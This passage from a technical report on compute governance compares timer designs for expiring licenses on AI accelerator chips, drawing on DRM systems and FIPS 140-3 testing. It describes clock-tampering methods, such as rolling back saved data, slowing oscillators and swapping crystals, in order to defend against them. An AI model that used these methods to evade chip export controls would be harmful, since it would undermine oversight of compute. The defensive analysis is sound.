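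The chip should use such a comparison only to speed its timer up. In the attack on Triad, late replies caused an enclave to slow its clock, and an owner with a courier could do the same to an accelerator by delaying replies for days. If the signed dates show that more time has passed than the timer counted, the chip can safely correct the timer. If they show less, the owner may have held the replies back, so slowing the timer should require a separate signed instruction from the issuer.

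A sealed on-site clock, like the one that could supply dates after a power cut, would make the check far stricter. If replies take at most one second and the chip compares two of them a day apart, the owner can hide a slowdown of at most about 0.002 percent.

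## What film rentals and software licenses show about offline expiry

Film, music and software companies have been putting expiring licenses on their customers' devices for more than 20 years. Like the owner of an accelerator, the customer controls the device's power, clock settings and network connection. Film and music companies usually use digital rights management (DRM), in which the seller encrypts the file and sends a license containing the decryption key and the conditions of use.

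### How a downloaded rental expires

A typical rental gives the customer 30 days to start the film and 48 hours to finish it after starting, according to the video software company Fora Soft. The app stores the license on the device, so the film will play without a network connection. Someone who rents a film on June 1 and starts it on the evening of June 30 has until the evening of July 2 to finish it.

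PlayReady, Microsoft's current DRM system, supports both kinds of limit. According to Microsoft's *License and Policies*, a license can carry a begin date, an end date and a number of seconds allowed after first play. Before decrypting anything, the player must check its clock and stop if the current time is outside those dates. To apply the limit after first play, it must also store the time playback began.

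Both periods run in calendar time. If the customer pauses the film and turns the tablet off for three days, the rental should be over when the tablet comes back on. A counter that stops when the tablet is off would let the customer spread the 48 hours over months.

The same two-part rule would suit a chip license. An issuer could give the owner 30 days from signing to activate a license, which would then last 90 calendar days. An honest owner would still get the full 90 days even if delivery took a few weeks, and a spare license left unactivated would be useless after 30 days. No license could run more than 120 days after signing, provided the chip has the correct date at activation and keeps time afterward.

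Subscriptions use a different arrangement, which could reduce the number of messages a data center needs. Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* recommends one "root" license with an end date and, for each film or song, a "leaf" license without one. When the customer pays for another month, the server renews only the root. A chip issuer could likewise give each accelerator a long-lived license and send the whole site one short renewal a month. But a thief with a copy of the renewal could keep a stolen chip running, so the message would have to list the chips it excludes.

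Ringtones play without anyone pressing play, so phone companies had to decide when their license period begins. *Mobile Content Security Requirements for OMA DRM V2 Enabled Terminals* (2008), from the phone industry group OMTP, covers ringtones licensed for a limited time. The period starts when the tone first plays, not when the phone receives or installs it. When the license expires, the phone must switch to a default tone, and it should tell the owner about the expiry without waiting for an incoming call. An accelerator has no similar fallback, and the nearest equivalent is a warning some days before expiry and enough time to save the job.

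OMTP also requires that a phone call interrupting a song with a limited number of plays doesn't use up another play. Petrie's chip designs are much harsher, since a restart wipes out the rest of the license.

### Where the player gets its time

Microsoft's older DRM for portable music players did not support expiring licenses. According to Microsoft's *Handling Protected Content*, devices built on it could take only music that the customer had bought. Expiring licenses needed a newer system, Windows Media DRM 10 for Portable Devices, which required a secure clock. The clock may not have been very secure by a chip designer's standards, because Directions on Microsoft's *Windows Media DRM 10 for Portable Devices* (2005) describes it as software-based.

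Microsoft's *Windows Media DRM Individualization Best Practices* (2004) introduced an online Secure Clock Service that gave players the time and protected against forged and replayed answers. According to Microsoft's *Secure Clock Server Details*, a player with no web connection could reach the service through the customer's computer. Like a courier serving an isolated data center, the computer carries messages that it shouldn't be able to alter. Microsoft's protocol specification requires the player to request a new time when its refresh date arrives, but a player with no web connection can get one only if the customer plugs it in.

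PlayReady lets manufacturers choose between two kinds of clock. Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* defines a "secure clock" as a hardware clock that resists tampering and takes its time only from a secure clock service. An "anti-rollback clock" may take its time from any source, including the user's own setting, but the software periodically checks that the clock has moved forward. If the user sets it back, PlayReady triggers what Microsoft's *Glossary and Abbreviations* calls a rollback event. A player with neither clock is not allowed to handle licenses with time limits.

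The anti-rollback clock is a version of the "latest time seen" rule, and it isn't guaranteed to advance while the device is off. Suppose a customer watches one hour of a 48-hour rental each Friday and, before each session, sets the clock to just after the end of the last one. If the software has nothing else to compare the clock with, the rental could last 48 weeks. Few people would do this for a film, but someone with 10,000 stolen accelerators would do it to extend the chips' licenses.

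Since version 4.5, PlayReady has also let the license server supply the time along with the license, much as a chip issuer could add the signing date to each license. A player whose clock is not set gets an error and contacts the server, and it can ask for the time alone. Microsoft requires companies with several license servers to keep the servers' clocks synchronized, and it requires players that upgrade to this feature to replace the time-limited licenses they already hold. A chip issuer would probably need both rules, so it should schedule any firmware update that improves its timer for a renewal date. Otherwise, every chip at an isolated site could need an extra license.

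The phone industry's standard, OMA DRM 2, came from the Open Mobile Alliance consortium. A US patent application summarizes its definitions. "DRM Time" is a secure time source that the user can't change. An "unconnected device", such as a music player that gets its licenses through a phone, may support DRM Time but doesn't have to. Under the draft text reproduced in Cover Pages (2004), a device must not grant a permission whose conditions it can't enforce. A player without a clock could therefore play a song the customer bought outright but not one that expires. OMTP left unconnected devices to future work, so its requirements don't cover the case closest to an isolated accelerator.

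Phones had trouble keeping DRM Time, the secure time used to enforce licenses, correct. Reinikainen, Hamalainen and Kiiskinen (2017), in the patent *Method, system, mobile device, apparatus and computer program product*, explain that the clock drifts without regular updates and that not every phone operator supplies the time. They propose fetching it from a mobile television network, for example every 30 minutes. The phone would store the difference between the broadcast time and the clock that the user sets, then use it to calculate the secure time when there is no signal. However, a license timer should never depend on a setting that the owner controls. A user without a signal could set the clock back a week and move the secure time back with it, unless the phone also adjusts the stored difference whenever the user changes the clock.

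In all these systems, a device without an acceptable clock could still play purchased content, but it couldn't receive expiring licenses. A chip regulator could similarly limit accelerators without a trustworthy timer to small allowances of work.

### When the clock is lost or set back

Microsoft's *Time Restrictions* lists the responses a seller could choose in Windows Media DRM. If the customer set the clock back, the software could delete the license or disable it until the customer corrected the clock, but by default it did neither. The seller could also set a grace period, zero hours by default, for devices whose clocks had become unset. The device took its last known secure time as a "best guess" at the current time and played the content if that guess fell within the grace period.

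On an accelerator, this kind of best guess would not count any time in storage, and the owner could return the clock to it by removing the battery again.

One alternative is to count uses, which requires no clock. *Method and apparatus for managing policies for time-based licenses on mobile devices*, a US patent, would allow a phone a fixed number of grace-period accesses, with separate settings for phones within network coverage and phones that are roaming. Because an accelerator can compute for months after a single start, it would need a limit on running hours instead, such as the 24-hour emergency allowance for a chip with a dead battery.

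Film companies have sometimes demanded a stricter response. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Secure Clock Clause in Contracts*, found in agreements with video services, requires a secure clock for all content with a time window. If the system detects a change to the clock, it must revoke the licenses for all such content. A viewer would have to download a few rentals again. At an isolated data center, where an oscillator fault could look like tampering, this would leave chips idle until a courier brought new licenses.

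Disabling the license is better for honest owners. But if the license starts working again as soon as the clock is right, a cheat can keep experimenting without penalty. If an accelerator needs a signed message to resume, the issuer also learns that something went wrong.

### How customers stretch a license

PlayReady's documentation includes a recipe for cheating it. In Microsoft's example, the steps are roughly these:

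1. The customer gets a license for one film on August 1, which ends on August 30, and a license for another on September 1, which ends on September 30.
2. The customer copies PlayReady's whole data store, including the records it uses to detect a clock that has gone backward.
3. Later, the customer sets the clock back to August 1 and restores the copy. Both films play.

Microsoft recommends adding a begin date to each license. The second film then won't play with the clock at August 1, because its license starts in September. The customer could keep a separate copy of the data store for each period, but this gets unwieldy as the collection grows.

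A begin date gives an accelerator almost no protection against this trick, because the chip needs only one license. An owner who restored that license's first-day records would set the clock to the same day, and the begin date would be satisfied every time. Microsoft's remedy works by making the cheat tedious for someone with hundreds of films, whereas a chip needs a monotonic counter or fuses that reveal the old copy. (Microsoft's example is hypothetical and gives no indication of how many customers have tried it.)

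Another PlayReady check would also work well for AI chips. Since version 3, the player has sent its clock reading with each license request, and Microsoft suggests that the server refuse the request if the reading is more than an hour off. An accelerator could include its clock reading in a signed renewal request. If its clock has run 10 percent slow for 90 days, the reading will be nine days behind. If honest couriers take at most three days, the issuer would notice the gap. The owner couldn't hide it by delaying the request, because that would only make the reading look older. Running the clock fast before the request would close the gap, but it would also use up the days gained.

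This check works only on owners who want to renew. A smuggler whose timer has stopped has no need to send a request.

### Software on machines that never connect

Some factories, laboratories and secure offices run licensed software on computers that never go online. *Support offline usage*, from the licensing company 10Duke, describes a procedure for them much like the one for an isolated accelerator. The customer downloads a signed license file on another computer, or gets it by email, and carries it over on a USB stick. The file works on only one machine and might last a year. An employee taking a laptop on a trip might instead check out a license for up to 14 days.

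10Duke recommends several checks against users who change the clock:

- Reject the license if the computer's date is earlier than the date on which the server issued it, allowing a few minutes for ordinary clock differences.
- Compare the time the program has been running with the change in the system clock.
- Compare the current time with the last valid time the program saw.
- Watch for repeated attempts to set the clock back.

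The issue date is only a lower bound. With a one-year license issued on January 1, a user who set the clock to January 2 every morning would pass that check forever. The running-time comparison can detect a clock that stops or moves back while the program is open, but not one that the user changes while it is closed. The last valid time would catch that change, as long as the user can't restore an old copy of it. All these checks run on the customer's own computer, where a skilled user could remove them from the program. They therefore work best against companies that worry about an audit or a lawsuit, which would be the least determined of CNAS's three kinds of attacker.

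Zebra, which makes industrial scanners, has a stricter rule. According to Zebra's *Time Tampering*, any backward change in the date or time causes a license error. The scanner gets its time from a network server or manual entry. If Zebra applies the rule literally, even correcting a clock that is five minutes fast would cause an error. A designer who wants to allow small corrections should limit their total as well as their size, because setting a clock back five minutes every ten minutes makes it run at half speed.

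Some software makers supply a USB key that holds the license and has its own battery-powered clock, so changing the computer's date has no effect. But when the battery dies, a paying customer may need a new key. The key also can't stop someone from running a program after removing its license check.

### Paying customers locked out

Clock faults have also locked out legitimate users. Rio's manual for its se510 music player warns that protected files may not play after the battery fully discharges. The customer had to recharge the player, connect it to a computer, transfer a track and log in to the service that sold the music. The player's clock should then match the computer's, according to the manual. If the player copied the computer's time, a user could also have set the player to any date by changing the computer's clock.

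SanDisk's support forum has two similar cases. In *Cant sync internal clock error*, a customer's player wouldn't accept protected music. The unit turned out to be defective, and a replacement solved the problem. In *Error Using Fuze+ with Rhapsody*, subscription music failed on one of a customer's two players. A helper suspected the secure clock and explained how to reset it with a menu command that appeared only while the user held down two keys. These reports don't show how often such clocks fail, and the helper's diagnosis was a guess. But a failure rate that a maker of music players could ignore could still disrupt a large cluster of accelerators.

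A wrong date can also block the repair. Microsoft's 2004 guide warns that a wrong computer clock may make valid security certificates appear expired, which may then stop the computer from setting up its DRM software. An accelerator can avoid this problem by checking the issuer's messages with a stored public key, as Roughtime clients do.

Nearly all these repairs required connecting to a network, which took a music customer a few minutes. An isolated data center would have to send a courier, so it needs more protection against interruptions. Reinikainen and colleagues mention that mobile television subscribers might receive two licenses at a time, one for the current month and one for the next, so a late renewal wouldn't interrupt service. An accelerator could hold the next license in the same way if both had fixed dates, although a thief could then use a stolen chip for up to 60 days instead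 of 30.

The issuer can also shut down. In 2008 Microsoft planned to turn off the servers that authorized songs from its closed MSN Music store. Streaming Media's *Microsoft Lets the Music Play* reports that after customers complained, the company promised they could keep playing their songs and moving them to new devices after the planned cutoff of August 31. Those customers had bought their music outright, but chip licenses would expire, so every accelerator would stop within one license term of the issuer closing. Before the first chip ships, the program therefore needs either a successor who can sign licenses or a rule for when the issuer must sign a final license with no end date.

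### Does a chip license repeat the weaknesses of DRM?

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) reviewed the CNAS and RAND proposals and called the approach "conceptually very similar" to DRM. An adversary with many chips can take some apart, extract the firmware and look for flaws. If every chip has the same flaw, finding it once unlocks them all, and the manufacturer may not be able to fix chips that the adversary already holds. Rohlf concludes that the system would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value. CNAS had pointed to the iPhone's security processor as a similar technology that has held up well. Rohlf replies that a government trying to evade export controls would invest far more than anyone trying to unlock a phone.

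Film DRM has a harder job than chip licensing in one respect. A pirate who decrypts a film once can share that copy with everyone, and nobody who has it needs to tamper with a clock. Unlocking one accelerator doesn't unlock any others, so someone who wants 10,000 accelerators has to defeat 10,000 timers. The long history of film piracy therefore doesn't show that chip licenses would fail.

This reply works only if the chips don't share a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit. Rohlf similarly distinguishes a software bug that works on every chip from an attack that has to extract a unique key from each one. The comparison with DRM is therefore a stronger objection to a timer that exists only in firmware than to Petrie's hardware security blocks, although a shared design mistake would let an attacker unlock those too.

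An accelerator is also worth far more than a film rental. If cheating cost $500 per device, that would be more than enough to protect a $5 rental, but it would add less than 2 percent to the cost of a $30,000 accelerator.

Accelerators also stay valuable for longer than films. A film earns much of its money soon after release, so a studio may not care much if someone defeats its rental clock two years later. An attacker who spends a year looking for a flaw in an accelerator's timer still has years to profit from it.

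Film companies keep some control over customers who cheat, because those customers want more films. According to Microsoft's 2004 guide, a license server could read the version of the customer's DRM software, and the player wouldn't play new content that required a later version. Someone who had cracked an old version would still need the seller's cooperation to watch the next release. An accelerator's owner already has everything needed to compute once the timer fails, so refusing to renew the license wouldn't stop the chip from working.

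## Assembling and testing a complete timer

A regulator has little power over an owner whose timer has failed, so the timer has to be sound when the accelerator ships. The three designs below show three of the ways to combine the parts from earlier sections, using the same 90-day license on 100,000 accelerators. Design A saves a count of powered-on time and needs no battery. Design B uses a secure real-time clock set by signed time stamps. Design C gives each chip small allowances of work that are lost when it powers off.

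Some of the figures are assumptions: each accelerator loses power without warning once a month, a courier's round trip takes three days, the owner can slow A's timer by at most 10 percent, 1 percent of B's batteries fail each year, and C's allowance lasts 12 hours at full speed.

All three designs begin with secure boot, which rejects unsigned or outdated firmware, and keep the compute units off until the timer's checks pass. They should also build a maximum license length into the chip, an idea from *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026). With a 90-day limit, someone who steals the signing key can't write a ten-year license and has to keep signing new ones, which gives the issuer time to replace the key.

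### Design A: a saved count of powered-on time

The counter and the two-slot record come from "Keeping the count through power loss". After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. The firmware reads the on-chip monotonic counter and finds the saved record that has a valid signature and the same number.
2. It compares the clock reference with an on-chip oscillator, using the ratio that the factory burned into fuses.
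3. It deducts the next 70 minutes from the license, writes the new record to the spare slot, raises the counter and reads it back.
4. It turns on the compute units, repeats step 3 every 70 minutes, and stops the chip when the license runs out.

Design A does not track the date, so it can lose only the count. If no record matches the counter, the firmware treats the allowance as zero, sends a nonce and waits for a replacement license. The issuer should set the replacement to end when the original would have ended if the chip had run continuously. Otherwise, an owner with five hours left could destroy the record and get another 90 days.

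If the timer runs at 90 percent of its proper speed, a 90-day license lasts 90/0.9 = 100 days of running. To keep it within 100 days, the on-chip oscillator can vary by only about 5 percent either way, because an owner can slow both clocks, as "Detecting a clock that has been slowed" explains. Power cuts don't extend the license, because the firmware deducts the time in advance. The timer doesn't limit calendar time, so a thief who stores the chip until 2030 still gets the 100 days.

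An honest owner whose chip crashes once a month loses about 1.75 hours over the term. The counter goes up about 37,500 times in five years, which is far too many for fuses, so the manufacturer has to give the chip protected on-chip memory that it can rewrite.

The code for a timer may be short. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes Keyfort, a 2026 system that gives enclaves on RISC-V processors (an open processor design) trusted time, protection against the restoration of old data, and secure migration, with about 750 lines of trusted code. Keyfort can move up to 16 kilobytes of an enclave's saved state to another device in 0.7 seconds. An accelerator program would need a similar feature to preserve a license when a technician replaces a failed board. However, Keyfort is not an accelerator timer, and a small code base doesn't stop an owner from slowing the clock the code relies on.

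### Design B: a secure real-time clock

Design B adds a battery, an oscillator and a seconds counter that sit inside a sealed module or on the accelerator itself. "Running a clock while the chip is switched off" describes the parts. The start-up steps are:

1. The firmware checks that the clock has run without a break. The battery voltage must be normal, the oscillator must not have raised its stop flag, and the random number in battery-backed memory must match the one in the license record.
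2. It adds the seconds counter to the signed starting time to get the date, and checks that this date isn't earlier than the latest one in protected memory.
3. It compares the date with the license's start and end dates and turns on the compute units if the license is current.
4. It repeats the check every minute while the chip runs.

If step 1 or 2 fails, the date is unknown and the chip doesn't compute. It generates a nonce, starts a timer and waits for a signed time stamp. When the stamp arrives, the firmware sets the date to the signed time plus the whole wait, following the rule in "Bringing in the time from outside". If a courier's round trip takes three days, with equal time each way, the clock ends up a day and a half fast, and an honest owner loses that much license time.

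A crystal accurate to 20 parts per million can be off by 7,776,000 × 0.00002 = 156 seconds over 90 days, or about 2.6 minutes. This is the clock's error without tampering, so it applies only while the owner can't reach the oscillator. If the owner can replace the crystal, and the chip's only other reference is an internal oscillator accurate to 2 percent, the license can last almost four days too long. With a total tolerance of 10 percent, as in design A, it can last ten days too long. The sealing accounts for nearly all the difference in overrun between designs A and B.

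At an assumed failure rate of 1 percent a year, 1,000 boards a year will need a fresh time stamp, or about 250 in each 90-day term. That rate is ten times the limit of one wrongful stop per 1,000 chips a year in the sample requirement from "Deciding what the license should count". To meet the limit, the firmware has to warn the owner early enough for technicians to replace at least nine in ten failing cells before the next power cut.

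### Design C: short allowances that vanish at power-off

Design C uses Petrie's security blocks, with the single signature per chip from "Counting clock cycles or operations":

1. Every block starts with an allowance of zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
2. The blocks generate nonces, and the chip combines them into one fingerprint.
3. The owner sends the fingerprint to the issuer, which signs it if the site's 90-day approval is still current.
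4. Each block checks the signature and sets its allowance to the fixed amount.
5. The allowance falls with each operation. Shortly before it runs out, the chip sends new nonces and keeps working while it waits for the reply. At a site with slow replies, it sends them earlier.

The 90-day limit exists only in the issuer's records, so the chip doesn't measure it. The issuer ends the license by no longer signing. Design C needs no separate rule for unknown time, because the chip handles every start as if the time were unknown.

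In Petrie's description, each new license adds to the allowance, so an owner could request a license every minute and build up months of work before the issuer stopped signing. Step 4 prevents this by setting the allowance to a fixed amount. An issuer could also look for unusually frequent requests, but an honest site with power trouble would make them too.

After the last signature, an owner can run the chip at full speed for at most about 12 hours. Pausing the chip can save unused hours for years, but only if its power never fails, so a thief who unplugs the chip to move it loses any that remain.

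The main burden is the number of messages, since two renewals a day for 100,000 chips come to 200,000 a day and 18 million over the term. The issuer needs to produce only 2.3 signatures a second if one signature covers a whole chip, but about 2,300 if each of a chip's 1,000 blocks needs its own. An issuer with just enough capacity for this routine load would take 12 hours to restart the whole cluster after a power cut, because every chip would need a renewal at once.

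### Overrun and operating burden

The table covers one 90-day term on all 100,000 accelerators. An asterisk marks a figure that rests on one of the assumptions above.

| | A: saved count | B: secure clock | C: short allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the license | 90 days of powered-on time | A calendar date | The issuer stops signing |
| Most that an owner can run past the limit | 10 days* | 2.6 minutes, if the clock stays sealed | 12 hours of work* |
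| Latest date for that extra use | None | The end date, plus 2.6 minutes | None, if the chip stays powered |
| Use left on a chip that a thief unplugs just after renewal | 100 days, at any time* | The rest of the 90 days | None |
| Routine renewals | 100,000 | 100,000 | 18 million* |
| Extra requests | Only for damaged records | About 250 for dead batteries* | 300,000 after single crashes*, and 100,000 after each site-wide outage |
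| Computing lost if the whole site loses power and a courier brings the replies | None beyond the restart | Up to 3,000 chip-days* | 300,000 chip-days* |

The figure for B's site-wide outage assumes that nobody noticed the 1,000 cells that died over a full year. For C, 100,000 chips each wait three days, losing 3.3 percent of the computing time in the term. Assuming an hour on an accelerator is worth $2, one outage costs the owner about $14 million.

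Twelve-hour allowances don't suit a courier, because a chip that waits three days for each reply would compute for only 12 hours in every 72. With week-long allowances, the chips could keep working between visits, and each would need only 13 renewals in the term. But an owner could then run the chips for up to ten days past the last signature (three days left on the old allowance, plus the new week), and an outage could lose the owner just as much computing time.

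*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* separates a slow loop, in which an authority issues licenses online, from a fast local loop that meters use. It requires that no running system depend on reaching the authority. Designs A and B meet that condition except when a record or a battery fails. Design C violates it because the chip must reach the authority at every restart, which also makes a stolen chip useless.

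### Choosing a design for each kind of site

The most important facts about a site are how messages reach it and whether inspectors can visit. An air-gapped site has no network link, so people carry its licenses in and out. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, such sites would renew through manual check-ins, with licenses on physical media.

| | Inspectors can visit | No inspections |
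|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | B, with the clock in a module on the board and one sealed on-site clock for boards with dead batteries | B, but only with the clock on the accelerator die or in a case that erases its key when someone opens it; otherwise C with week-long allowances |
| Intermittently connected | A, with week-long licenses that renew automatically | C, with an allowance slightly longer than the longest expected disconnection |

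At an inspected site with a usable connection, A's main weakness matters less when the license is shorter. A week-long license on a timer that runs 10 percent slow allows at most 7.8 days of running, and inspectors will notice if a rack of chips has gone into storage. An air-gapped site can't renew every week without frequent courier trips, so it needs a longer license, which in turn requires a calendar expiry date.

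An uninspected site is harder to protect because nobody will see a replaced crystal. A clock module exposed on the board is therefore a poor choice there, and C's power-off rule protects against theft better than any clock, though it leaves the owner with idle chips after each outage. If the buyer won't accept the idle time and the manufacturer can't protect the clock, the regulator should question whether a license is enough to justify the sale.

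Most of the hardware in the table doesn't exist yet, whereas Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now. For the next few years, the realistic choice is therefore a firmware version of A at sites that admit inspectors. This also depends on whether existing accelerators have enough protected memory for the counter.

### An acceptance test

The closest model for testing such a timer is FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2019 as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*. It sets four levels of security across eleven areas, including physical security, firmware and self-tests. Manufacturers send their products to independent, accredited laboratories, and a joint US and Canadian program validates the results.

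*FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) requires testers to describe their method and tools and summarize what happened, not just answer yes or no. To test whether a device erases its keys, the tester triggers the erasure and then tries to use each key. Evaluators should test a timer the same way, by trying to run a real computation after every failure, because a "license expired" message doesn't prove that the compute units are off.

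The evaluator can use the production firmware throughout. The term is part of the signed license, so a test with a one-hour license runs the same code as one with a 90-day license.

| Attack | What the evaluator does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | Restarts the chip by every available route, including sleep, debug mode and older signed firmware | No route adds time or skips a check |
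| Power cuts | Cuts the power at 10,000 random moments, and also just before, during and after a save | A never records less use than really took place; B keeps the right date or reports it as unknown; C always restarts at zero |
| Restored data | Copies all off-chip memory on the first day and writes it back later; swaps the memory between two boards | The chip doesn't compute on old or foreign data, and a new license revives it |
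| Slowed reference | Lowers the clock reference by 1 to 50 percent, suddenly and gradually, and then stops it, at the highest and lowest rated temperatures and voltages | A counts at least 90 percent of real time or stops; B's date doesn't change; C allows no extra operations |
| Withheld time stamps | Holds replies for an hour, for three days and past the maximum wait; delivers them after a restart or to another chip | The chip's date is never behind the true date by more than the timer's rated error, and it rejects replies that are too late or meant for another chip |
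| Dead batteries | Removes the cell, fits a new one, and lowers the voltage in small steps | The chip treats the date as unknown and doesn't compute until it gets a signed time |

The 10,000 power cuts take two weeks at two minutes per restart. In the slowed-reference test, the evaluator should also try running the clock slow for 59 minutes of each hour and at normal speed for the other, and should slow the clock while the chip waits for a time stamp.

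The allowed failure rate determines how many chips to test. In the earlier example, at most 1 percent of stolen chips could still be running 15 days after their licenses ended. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a laboratory must test 299 chips without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. The chips would cost about $9 million at $30,000 each, though most should survive the test. Showing with the same confidence that there is at most one wrongful stop per 1,000 chips a year takes about 3,000 chip-years without a wrongful stop, which is more than a laboratory can manage. A cooperative data center with about 12,000 chips could complete that test in one 90-day license term.

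These statistics measure only chance variation between chips, and an attacker's method either works on nearly every chip or fails. The evaluator therefore also has to hire people to break the timer, then estimate what each successful attack would cost on the ten-thousandth chip. The design fails if any of these costs is below the limit in the requirement, for example half the price of the accelerator.

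Petrie wants researchers without ties to the chipmakers to do this work, because a manufacturer has reasons to keep the mechanism cheap and unobtrusive. For hardware designs, Petrie also suggests taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to find changes secretly made during design or manufacturing. The evaluator should pick these chips from ordinary shipments, because a laboratory that tests only the samples the manufacturer sends would miss such changes.

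No standard yet defines how capable these hired attackers should be. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry and government. It ranked specifications for top-tier attack testing, matched to the adversary, second among its most cost-effective priorities. Several of the paper's researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells such testing. The gap still matters for license timers, because two laboratories could spend very different sums testing the same design and both report a pass.

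### What FIPS 140-3 leaves untested

A device could meet FIPS 140-3 and still be a bad license timer, because the standard is about protecting secrets and a clock that runs at half speed exposes none. At its two highest security levels, the standard requires a device to shut down or erase its unprotected secrets if the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range (Schaffer). These rules do not cover clock frequency, so a license timer also needs a frequency limit, with its own test.

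NIST's standard also makes the operator responsible for deciding whether the protection is sufficient and for accepting the remaining risk, but under an operating license, the operator is the likely attacker. The license issuer would have to take over the operator's responsibilities, including approving the requirement and keeping the test reports. NIST warns that meeting the standard doesn't ensure that a particular device is secure. It describes the goal as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and the gain from attacking a $30,000 accelerator is unusually high.

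The standard also sets no limit on overrun or on wrongful stops in a large cluster, and it doesn't cover the issuer's ability to answer 100,000 requests at once. The issuer should rehearse this last case before the first license expires by cutting the power to a test cluster and timing how long it takes to get every chip running again.

Some parts of the standard do apply directly, and they are still changing. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists an April 2026 update that requires laboratories to evaluate physical sources of randomness under several operating conditions after December 31, 2026. Design C depends on its random source working across such conditions. If cold or low voltage made the source repeat itself, the owner could bring back an old nonce and reuse its license. The update also covers how manufacturers must justify combining several ring oscillators, which Petrie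 suggests doing to strengthen the nonces. On November 20, NIST added guidance on environmental testing, so a test plan from this summer already needs checking against it. FIPS 140-3 is based on the 2012 edition of an international standard, and the third edition, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), has since come out.

### Telling cheating from faults in the field

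A timer that passes laboratory tests will still produce odd readings in use, so each renewal request should include a signed log of restarts, rejected records, clock comparisons, battery warnings and waiting times. The issuer can then compare logs from timers at the same site, which is often the only way to tell a fault from an attempt to cheat.

| Sign | More likely a fault | More likely cheating |
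|---|---|---|
| Power cuts | The whole site loses power at once, and the utility confirms it | The same racks keep losing power just before a save |
| Rejected record | One board, with a damaged record after a crash | A record with a valid signature that is many saves old |
| Slow clock | One board, or the eight in a server that share a reference | Hundreds of servers, all slow by the same percentage |
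| Lost battery power | Old cells that gave warnings first | Cells in good condition that all fail in the same week |
| Slow time stamps | Delays that match the courier's records | Replies that always arrive just inside the maximum wait |

None of these signs is conclusive. A technician may restore a backup in good faith, and a bad production batch can make new cells fail together. Rare patterns also turn up by chance in a large cluster. If saves are 70 minutes apart, a random power cut has about a 7 percent chance of falling in the last five minutes before a save. The odds of three such cuts in a row are about 1 in 2,700, so among 100,000 chips that each crash three times in a term, about 36 will show this pattern by accident. Six in a row should happen by accident on about one chip in 7.5 million. The issuer should set its thresholds according to the size of the cluster, and respond to a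 single suspicious chip with a question or a visit before withholding a license.

Inspectors can find tampering that a log can't show, such as a clock board wired in place of the crystal. ISO/IEC's *Testing cryptographic modules in their operational environment* provides checklists for installation, configuration and operation that an inspection program could adapt. If an owner has altered 1 percent of the boards, inspectors who open 299 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered board. They have to choose the boards themselves and arrive at short notice. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware, but its designers don't consider that level feasible yet.

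An owner who has defeated a chip's timer no longer needs to renew its license, so the issuer stops receiving its logs. The logs also stop when a chip breaks or its owner retires it. To distinguish these cases, the issuer should ask owners to return each retired chip or prove that it was destroyed, and should first investigate any chips that are unaccounted for.
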